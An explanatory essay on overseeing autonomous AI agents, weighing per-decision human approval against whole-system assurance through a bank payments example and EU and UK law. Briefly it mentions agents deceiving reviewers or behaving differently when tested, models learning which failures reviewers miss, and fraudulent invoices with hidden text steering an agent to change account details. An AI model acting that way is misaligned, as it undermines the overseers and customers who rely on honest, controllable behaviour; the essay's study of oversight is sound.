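# Human Oversight of Autonomous AI Agents: Reviewing Each Decision or Assuring the Whole System

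## What it means to review a decision and to assure a system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people watching an AI system in use and stepping in when it causes harm or is about to. Until recently, most AI systems produced one output at a time, such as a credit score or a reading of a medical scan, which a person could accept or reject. This works poorly for AI agents, which take many actions in a row, often faster than anyone can read them, and some of those actions move money or delete files. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about how to oversee agents. Some want a person to keep approving each of an agent's decisions. Others think people can instead establish that the agent behaves acceptably as part of a larger system of limits, monitors and responsible staff.

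### What an agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools towards a goal, with little step-by-step instruction. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, connected to tools, which are functions the model can call to read or change something outside itself. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as by sending an email or making a bank transfer. An agent's tools determine what it can do, but its owner configures how much of that it does without asking, so the same agent can wait for permission at every step or run alone for hours.

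Suppose a bank runs an agent that pays suppliers for its business customers. The agent has five tools: one to read invoices and customers' messages, one to look up a recipient's account details, one to check the payer's balance, one to edit a recipient's stored details, and one to send the payment. It makes 200,000 payments a day, or a little over two a second around the clock. If each payment takes five tool calls, the agent takes a million actions a day. Such tools are ordinary. Among public servers that offer tools to agents, Stein counted 47 that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

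Many tasks are much longer than paying an invoice. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 test tasks built from the procedures of a large payments company. In each, an agent has to find the rule that currently applies among hundreds of documents, some out of date, then query records, ask the customer for approvals, act, and check what happened. The reference solutions average 111.8 tool calls, and one of the models tested averaged 191.3. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of coding sessions in which a user keeps giving feedback, one of the longest sessions took the agent more than 1,000 steps.

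Most of these actions have no effect outside the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. Instead it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, affected anything outside the agent. A person approving all 98 would have spent almost all their attention on harmless steps. The number of actions is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions need a person, and somebody has to decide in advance which actions are consequential.

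### Reviewing and assuring

Per-decision review means a person approves or rejects an agent's action before it takes effect. Zhao and colleagues require that an approval cover the actual operation and its terms, come from someone authorized to give it, and precede execution. A customer who has given the bank a general instruction to "pay my suppliers" has not approved a transfer of €9,400 to a particular account.

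System-level assurance is justified confidence that the whole system behaves acceptably without a person checking each action. That confidence comes from tests, limits, monitoring and audits. The idea comes from the engineering of dependable computers, where Wang and colleagues describe dependability as service that people can justifiably trust under stated conditions. Justifying that trust requires evidence, which engineers may present in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use under stated conditions. The stated conditions limit the claim, so a good record on domestic payments in euros supports little confidence about payments in foreign currency.

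The "whole system" includes more than the model. It includes operating limits on the actions, amounts, counterparties and conditions under which the agent may act without asking. It also includes automated monitors, which are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that check the agent's actions and can block or flag them. The staff responsible for the system are part of it too, as is a kill switch that lets them halt or restrict the agent immediately. Assurance has to cover the agent's intermediate steps as well as the result. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays out the full $60 breaks this rule even if a refund later restores the balance.

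The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares three older terms for people's roles in relation to a running system. With a human in the loop, a person intervenes in every decision cycle, which the Commission thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. With a human on the loop, the system acts alone while a person watches and can step in (the Commission also counts intervention during design). With a human in command, people oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide whether, when and how to use it. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), draft guidance for financial institutions, still uses all three terms.

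A human in the loop who sees every action is doing per-decision review. Human-in-command is closest to system-level assurance, and human-on-the-loop is somewhere between the two. But none of these arrangements is assurance on its own. A director with the authority to switch off the payments agent may still have no evidence about how it behaves. The European Commission said that, other things equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

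*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. A process with a person in the loop produces no output without them, while a process with a person on the loop runs by default, and the person can stop or alter it. Suppose the bank's clerk goes to lunch. Payments stop if each one waits for the clerk's click, but they continue if each one leaves after sixty seconds unless the clerk objects. The effects are opposite even though the two screens might look almost identical and the two designs sit one level apart on the well-known scales that rank degrees of automation.

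According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in-the-loop approval gives the strongest control but is slow and turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows, on-the-loop monitoring depends on vigilance that fades, and review of aggregate performance catches harm to individuals late. The same text calls approval of every action in a long agent task impossible by construction, but a bank could approve every payment its agent makes if it hired enough clerks. At thirty seconds a payment, reviewing 200,000 payments a day would take about 1,670 hours, or some 208 clerks on eight-hour shifts. The bank would lose most of what it wanted from the agent, and it would still need to know whether the clerks were paying attention.

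### Before, during and after

People can set limits before an agent runs, approve or stop its actions while it runs, and audit what it did afterwards. Baum and Laux distinguish review during operation from later review by whether a person can intervene before a given output takes effect. If a bank holds the day's payments until a clerk checks them at five o'clock, the check is still part of operation, despite the delay. If the clerk reads the same list the next morning, after the money has gone, the review can improve only later payments.

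Agents put the most strain on the middle point. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, observe that agents produce streams of small actions without clear decision points, and that actions which matter little individually may matter a great deal together. Stopping to approve each one defeats the purpose of having an agent, while watching totals is too coarse to catch harms whose pattern shows only later. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning for next time. They argue that as automation grows, the useful work shifts from monitoring to what the supervisor does before and after the agent runs. The owner writes down rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, lets the agent run, then inspects the logs and revises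 the rules.

Managers have long delegated to people in this way, but they can ask a subordinate whether she understands why an instruction matters. Baum and colleagues find no guarantee that talking to an agent will correct its dispositions, so the owner has to put more of what matters to them into the written limits. Their proposal still allows people to intervene during operation, and the escalation conditions specify when the agent must stop and call a person.

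### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, terms that writers use loosely and often as synonyms. Control covers technical and operational measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure. Oversight covers policy, governance and review after the fact, and works through detection, remedy and incentives. For example, a rule that blocks any payment above €10,000 is control, while a monthly meeting that examines the blocked payments and moves the threshold is oversight. The distinction matters in practice because oversight prevents harm only where it can trigger control measures. An alert about a strange payment cannot prevent harm if nobody can stop the payment.

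The distinction between reviewing a decision and assuring a system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end. One can describe the inspector as overseeing an automated line, or describe the line and inspector together as one system with a human in the loop. Both descriptions fit the same factory, but they require someone to defend different claims. Anyone who says that the payments agent is safe should therefore say whether "the agent" includes the monitor and the clerk.

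The meaning of "oversight" remains unsettled. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly, as deliberate human activity to reduce an AI system's risks by monitoring and intervening. This includes correcting single outputs in real time and reviewing aggregate behaviour. Baum and Laux use a narrower definition, in which an overseer stands outside the process, so a clerk who must click "approve" on every payment is, in that role, a component of the process. The broad sense is more common and more convenient, but it can obscure the fact that a required signature shows only that somebody signed. The narrow sense draws attention to this, and Gaube and colleagues reach much the same conclusion because they judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe.

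### The irony of automation

The worry that people make poor supervisors of machines is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where designers automated the routine work and left the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it failed. She argued that the more a machine does, the less ready its operator is to take over. Skills deteriorate without use, so even an experienced operator loses them after years of monitoring. An operator called in suddenly also lacks knowledge of the plant's current state, which takes time to build up. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average.

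Bainbridge argued from earlier studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms can take over this task, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. She saw a deeper problem when a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The person then cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions seem acceptable.

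The points about knowledge and attention carry over to a bank, but not everything does, because a clerk does not have to steady a boiler by hand and most payments can wait a few minutes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply these two points directly to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They add that the user of an agent often has to get a task done while also guarding against the agent's mistakes. Bainbridge's own advice offers little support to either side of the present dispute. She wanted a reliable automatic response where failures come too fast for people, and she thought that nobody should build the process if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

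Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, is one of two mechanisms that explain much of why review weakens. A reviewer who sees the agent's proposed recipient first starts from that answer and looks for reasons to disagree, instead of working out the recipient independently. Even careful reviewers can have this bias, because trusting a system that is nearly always right is usually sensible, but the same habit lets the rare error through.

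Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many approval requests. It results from the number of requests, whatever the person thinks of the machine. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who keep approving prompts so that the agent can continue, until they no longer pay close attention to what they are approving. Each additional request, even a well-chosen one, leaves less attention for the others. A bank that adds an approval step after every incident may end up scrutinizing important payments less closely.

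### Three ways a payment can go wrong

The payments agent can fail in ways that call for different defences.

The agent can confuse two suppliers with similar names and pay the wrong one. The evidence is in the invoice, so an attentive clerk who compares the two names before the money leaves would catch the error.

An agent that pays invoices can obey a fraudulent instruction. Suppose a criminal sends an invoice claiming that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent edits the stored account details and then pays. A clerk who sees only the final payment will find that it matches the bank's own records exactly. To catch the fraud, the clerk would have to question the earlier edit. A limit that forbids the agent to change account details and pay into them on the same day would stop the fraud without human review.

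The agent can also make many small errors of one kind. Suppose it mishandles a fee and overpays by €3 on 2 per cent of payments, which adds up to 4,000 errors and €12,000 a day. A person approving payments one at a time could approve every one in good faith, because no single payment looks worth stopping. An auditor comparing monthly totals would find the fault quickly, but only after the bank had lost money.

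There are three positions on how to guard against such failures: a person should approve each consequential decision, assurance of the whole system can replace that approval, or an agent should gain autonomy in stages as evidence about it accumulates. Much of the disagreement is about facts. What share of harmful actions do human reviewers catch when they review many decisions, and do automated monitors catch more? How much evidence would show that the failure rate, the share of decisions that cause a defined serious harm, is low enough, when even one in a million would mean a harmful payment about every five days? Will an agent behave in use as it did in tests, given that some models can tell when they are being tested? Can limits on single actions contain a harm that arises only from many actions combined? Measurement cannot settle one further question, which is about values: whether a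 customer whose money has gone astray is owed a decision that a particular person made and can answer for.

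## The case for a person approving each consequential decision

Supporters of per-decision review can accept that a person should check only some of the bank's 200,000 daily payments. Mitchell and colleagues, who want stronger human oversight of agents, would leave routine actions to the agent within set limits and save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. Suppose the bank sends 1 per cent of its payments to a person, choosing large sums, new recipients and recipients whose account details have just changed. At five minutes each, those 2,000 payments take about 167 hours, or 21 clerks on eight-hour shifts. A bank can afford this, but it still needs a reason to use people for these checks rather than a better program.

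### Why a person, and why beforehand

Some actions cannot be undone. An instant transfer in euros reaches the recipient within about ten seconds, and once a fraudster has moved the money on, the bank can do little except ask for it back. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before deployment cannot deal with such cases, because an agent works flexibly across many tasks and nobody can list every sequence of actions it might take. People also miss errors when they read the finished output. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people have to judge an agent's actions while it runs.

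A simple calculation shows where this argument has most force. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *c* the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss that nobody can recover afterwards, and *r* the cost of one review. Review pays for itself when *p* × *c* × *L* is greater than *r*. Suppose a thirty-second check costs €0.25 and catches half of all harmful payments. If one payment in a million is harmful, the average loss would have to exceed €500,000 before checking every payment was worthwhile. But if one in a thousand payments to newly changed accounts is fraudulent, even a five-minute check costing €2.50 pays for itself once the loss exceeds €5,000. (These figures are invented, and the formula omits harms that are hard to price, such as the failure of a small firm whose money went astray.)

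A reviewer may also have information that the system lacks. A clerk might remember that a supplier went bankrupt last week, or that the customer phoned this morning to dispute an invoice. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against counting on the agent to ask for help with unusual cases. Automated systems are often poor at assessing their own limits, it points out, and even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built in a way to hand over. In one of its examples, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally in 2016 after failing to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Autopilot could not have asked the driver for help with a truck it had not detected. The bank should therefore decide in advance which payments wait for a person, and not leave the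 choice to the agent.

Human reviewers also probably make different mistakes from the agent, whereas a second AI model may make the same ones. If the agent misses 10 per cent of forged invoices and an independent check also misses 10 per cent, only 1 per cent get past both. If the second check is an AI model with similar training and the same weaknesses, the figure could be close to 10 per cent. A clerk reading a printed invoice, for instance, is not affected by hidden text that instructs the agent to change an account number. This advantage can be lost if clerks trust the agent's output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

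The other arguments concern what an organisation owes to the person affected. An average failure rate is little comfort to someone whose own case went wrong. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) that what is representative of a large part of a population may not be true of an individual, and that the legal rules concern decisions about individuals. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades based on schools' past performance. The EDPS reports that about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that students from disadvantaged backgrounds suffered disproportionately. A strong student at a school with weak past results could receive a lower grade because of how earlier students had performed, even if the national results looked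 reasonable.

That student needed contestability, meaning that a person affected by a decision can get an explanation, give their side and have somebody reverse the decision if it was wrong. This is a good argument for human review, but it supports review on request more clearly than approval in advance. If automated payments went wrong less often than payments approved by clerks, a supplier would have good reason to prefer a bank that automated them, provided that somebody there would investigate a missing payment and send the money again. Approval in advance matters most when a later remedy would come too late.

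### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. This is a looser demand than requiring a human in the loop, which is how people sometimes read the Act. Of the five paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, only the last requires people to confirm individual outputs.

Paragraph 1 requires developers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Oversight is one safeguard among several, since the paragraph refers in particular to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks,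 autonomy and context of use. The provider, which develops the system, can build the measures in, specify them for the deployer that uses the system, or both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
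- (c) interpret the system's output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These are all abilities, and a deployer could largely provide them with trained staff, a good monitoring screen and a kill switch. Nothing in the list requires the staff to look at each output before it takes effect.

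Paragraph 5 is stricter, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Legislators could therefore have required human approval of every output from other kinds of system, but they did so only for this one.

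Supporters of per-decision review can still find some help in (d). The power to reverse an output is of little use if the output is a payment that nobody can recover. A deployer might therefore have to hold irreversible actions until a person has a real chance to override them, which comes close to requiring approval. This is an inference from the wording, and courts will have little chance to test it before the duties apply.

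The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the Act's high-risk duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. A timetable from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the duties that now start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for stand-alone systems in uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would probably not cover the payments agent, although it would cover a system that scores loan applicants at the same bank.

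### Automated decisions about individuals

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to a right to a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. This intervention usually comes after the decision and only if the person asks, so even Article 22 does not require somebody to approve every automated decision in advance.

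The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA Holding* judgment of 7 December 2023 made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving an unfavourable score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. An organisation can therefore breach the article even if nobody affected has invoked it, as the EDPB (the board of Europe's data protection authorities) and the EDPS noted in a joint opinion of 2026.

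Most of the payments agent's work falls outside Article 22 because it concerns companies, not individuals. But a fraud score that leads the bank to freeze a self-employed plumber's account could fall within it, even if a clerk carries out the final step.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 through a second Digital Omnibus, the one on data protection rather than AI. The proposal would replace the right with an exhaustive list of cases in which organisations may take solely automated decisions, and would specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The EDPB and EDPS welcomed the attempt to clarify the contract point, but feared the wording would suggest that automation is acceptable whenever there is a contract. They wanted the article to remain a prohibition with exceptions. *Assessment of the first draft*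 (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the restructuring. Governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later the European Parliament still had no position, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), so the old Article 22 still applied.

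The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The restriction now covers only significant decisions that rest at least partly on "special category" data, such as data about health or ethnicity, as Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025* explains. For other significant automated decisions, an organisation must inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement.

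The legal case for having a person approve each decision is weaker than the moral one, because European and British law both give people more power to challenge an automated decision than to insist that a person make it.

### Agents that wear down their reviewers

Meaningful human involvement depends on people who are capable of it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents erodes this capability; in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." They are concerned more with critical thinking than with the practical skills that Bainbridge's operators lost. Someone who hands work to an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider another explanation, and a newcomer may never learn to do the job. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers came to assume that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed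 its tests.

The evidence for lasting decline is uneven. Some of it is developers' own accounts, and some comes from people writing essays with a chatbot, which is different from supervising an agent all day. Mitchell and colleagues themselves describe some of these findings as initial. Still, the mechanism is plausible and fits what researchers have long known about other kinds of automation.

Poor review could also make the agents worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. A tired reviewer tends to approve a fluent explanation quickly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next reviewer less careful. A model might also learn which failures reviewers rarely look for. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a potential risk and have not measured it.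 At the bank, clerks who approve every payment that has a tidy explanation would be helping to train the agent to write such explanations.

Their remedies would redesign the reviewer's job. Some deliberately slow the reviewer down. A clerk could type the account number from the invoice before seeing the one the agent proposes, so that the clerk's view is independent of the agent's. For a very large payment, the clerk could be prompted to state what assumption the approval rests on. Other remedies reduce the reviewer's workload by having ordinary programs check whatever needs no judgement and by presenting related actions as a batch.

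Managers can also rotate staff between tasks, enforce breaks, and have clerks regularly process invoices without the agent, so that somebody at the bank still knows how. The person who reviews a payment should not benefit from its approval, and targets should not reward clerks for working faster by checking less carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, to test whether reviewers notice them. Suppose the bank adds 20 false invoices a day to the 2,000 that clerks review, and the clerks catch 12. The estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, give or take about 21 percentage points. After 20 working days and 400 planted invoices, the margin of error would shrink to about five points. The bank could then see whether the clerks' attention was declining and respond with rest or training. But this is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues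 acknowledge, and clerks might learn to spot planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns a document for its user to judge, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but a tired reviewer has to read those too, and an explanation can inspire unwarranted trust. They reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such models and because approvals from worn-out reviewers are a poor basis for training them. These replies are reasonable but do not show that the proposed remedies work. Many of the remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, a few are new, and early evidence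 suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance.

### Whether fully autonomous agents should exist

Mitchell, Ghosh and two other colleagues had gone further in an earlier paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They ranked systems by how much control people give up, from programs in which a model's output has no influence on what the program does next to systems that write and run their own code without human constraints. They argued that the risks to people increase as people give up more control. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy, and argued that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk because people keep some control.

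Supporters of case-by-case approval fear losing the kind of human check that caught a false alarm in June 1980, when American warning computers indicated a large Soviet missile attack. Officers compared the warning with radar and satellite data, which showed no missiles, and the military later traced the fault to a computer chip. The officers had very little time, but they had independent evidence and the authority to reject the warning.

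The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title may suggest. A payments agent with fixed tools, operating limits and a kill switch is not fully autonomous in this sense, even if no clerk approves its payments, so the argument does not establish that a person must approve each consequential action. The paper also compares agents with more and less autonomy, and gives less attention to how an agent's errors compare with those of the people it would replace.

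### When the approver takes the blame

The main objection to individual approval is that it may protect the organisation better than it protects anyone else. Ben Green made this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 policies. He found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. As a result, the policies lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The EDPS similarly worries that organisations will neglect testing because they expect reviewers to catch whatever goes wrong.

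In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human closest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. That person absorbs the blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system and its makers. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators criticised the driver and also found that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers were paying attention, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

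Office workers can end up in a similar position. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. The EDPS recounts that advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but performance targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued, and many processed the notices without a proper review.

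Defenders of individual review can accept all of this and argue that it applies only to sham review. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from the researcher Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that suit the role. The EDPS adds that the reviewer should not bear sole responsibility for meeting these conditions, because the organisation controls working hours, interfaces and targets. On this account, Robodebt's staff could in theory stop a wrong notice, but management gave them reasons not to.

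The law offers some support for this reply, since appointing a nominal reviewer does not necessarily free an organisation from its duties. When the ICO examined recruitment, many employers said their automated tools only supported decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the regulator found there was often no meaningful human involvement, and that the tools were in practice making decisions with significant effects on candidates. Defenders can also try to meet Green's demand for evidence, for example by planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

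Defenders of individual approval cannot assume that these conditions hold. Experiments on reviewers can help to show whether clerks can stay attentive across 2,000 payments a day. Even good review does not settle who should answer for the mistakes that get through, although finance has rules that can hold senior managers personally liable. If the bank cannot give its clerks the time, information and authority they need, a consistent defender of individual approval has to conclude that the agent should make fewer of these payments, even if customers wait longer for their money.

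## The case for assuring the whole system

Supporters of system-level assurance start from the same weaknesses in human review, but conclude that it should not be the main safeguard. If clerks cannot properly check payments as fast as an agent makes them, the bank should instead show that the agent, the limits on it, the monitors and the staff together keep harm to an acceptable level. Several financial regulators now lean this way, though none proposes removing people from the process.

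### Where regulators and firms stand

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told other central bankers in June 2026 that nobody had designed the existing rules with autonomous agents in mind, and that having a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She was thinking of agents that shop and pay for consumers and agents that trade in financial markets. A customer who asks an agent to keep the fridge stocked does not want to approve every purchase. Regulators have to decide how someone can consent to many purchases at once, and who bears the loss when one of them is wrong. In trading, she worried that agents would all react to an event in the same way and make a market panic worse. Checking each firm's models separately would not reveal that danger, so she wanted to know whether the financial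 system as a whole could observe and contain what agents do.

Breeden spoke of *all* agent actions, which leaves room for people to approve some, and she said only that more sophisticated governance "may be needed". Still, Phoebe Seers of Reuters described the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. 华尔街见闻's *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘* recounts that, answering questions afterwards, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched. She added that a human must take responsibility for the model, so she would keep personal responsibility even without human approval of every action.

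At three roundtables that the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. They also doubted their usual way of validating a model, which is to understand how its inputs lead to its outputs. Several wanted risk managers to put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of broader AI systems. These firms have an interest in cheaper oversight, but they would also have to make the older methods work.

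In Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) considered having a person check individual outputs of generative AI inadequate. They wanted institutions to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as they would for a process without AI. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), likewise expects assurance to shift towards the whole system, meaning the model, its data, the workflow around it and the people accountable for the outcome.

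The FSB's guidance combines the two approaches. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists human oversight as one of 12 proposed practices, which also include data governance and performance management. The FSB also wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). 葉 (2026) explains in *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* that the final version keeps the human in the loop as one of four forms of oversight. The guidance is not binding, but the FSB's members include 71 financial authorities in 25 jurisdictions, which will probably use it when deciding what to expect of banks.

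In practice, firms remain cautious. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed the industry for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Some 80 per cent of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported, but the result still suggests that most of the argument for system-level assurance concerns agents that firms have not yet been willing to release.

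### Labour and delay

The simplest argument for assurance is the amount of labour needed to review every decision. Checking each of the bank's 200,000 daily payments for 30 seconds would fill some 208 eight-hour shifts a day, weekends included. If each clerk works 220 days a year, the bank needs about 346 clerks, even without breaks. At €30 an hour, the reviews cost €50,000 a day, or some €18 million a year. Twice as many payments would need twice as many clerks, whereas software that checks 200,000 payments against a limit can check 400,000 at little extra cost.

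Payments arrive unevenly, which makes matters worse. Spread over 24 hours, the 208 shifts put about 70 clerks on duty at any moment, and together they can review 8,400 payments an hour. Suppose a fifth of the day's payments, or 40,000, arrive between nine and ten in the morning. By ten o'clock, 31,600 are waiting, and the last of them will wait almost four hours. The clerks have little spare capacity as new payments keep arriving, so they need nearly 22 hours to clear the backlog, finishing shortly before the next morning's rush. To avoid a queue, the bank would need about 333 clerks working during that hour.

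The earlier test of whether review pays for itself compared the loss it prevents, *p* × *c* × *L*, with the cost of the check, *r*. Where speed matters, the cost of delay, *d*, belongs on the same side as *r*, so review is worthwhile only if *p* × *c* × *L* is greater than *r* + *d*. In the earlier example, checking every payment at €0.25 each paid for itself only if the average loss exceeded €500,000. If delay also costs customers €0.25 a payment, in missed discounts and calls to the helpline, the threshold doubles to €1 million. (The figure for delay is as invented as the others.)

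Delay does the most harm when the agent's job is to stop something. Suppose a thief has taken over a customer's account and is sending out €900 a minute. If an alert waits 20 minutes for a clerk, the customer loses €18,000. If software freezes the account at once and a clerk reviews the freeze 20 minutes later, a false alarm leaves an honest customer embarrassed and unable to pay at a shop until then. 葉 cites an example from the FSB's guidance, in which a large international bank uses a system of agents to watch more than 80 million transaction signals a day. At 30 seconds a signal, people would need about 83,000 eight-hour shifts a day to review them all. The bank's fraud losses in the first half of 2026 were more than 20 per cent lower than a year earlier. That is encouraging, but the bank may have changed other things in the same period.

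This example applies less to the payments agent, because a bank can lift a mistaken freeze within the hour but may never recover a mistaken payment. Many suppliers would also accept a short wait in exchange for a safer payment. The argument from speed is therefore strong for agents that block transactions but weaker for agents that send money.

The arithmetic also does not rule out the more moderate form of per-decision review. Mitchell and colleagues do not ask people to approve everything, and a bank needs only 21 clerks to review 1 per cent of its payments. But nobody then looks at the other 198,000 payments. Someone has to choose which payments the clerks see, and needs evidence that the rest are safe enough to leave unreviewed. Selective review therefore depends on some system-level assurance. This is the hardest argument for assurance to rebut, and it applies however cheap clerks become.

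### What an assurance case contains

Assurance cases developed from the safety cases used in industries where one accident can kill many people. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators set out in writing why each installation was safe, and submit this safety case to the regulator. Engineers have since used the same structure to support other claims, such as that a system is secure, and the term "assurance case" covers these too.

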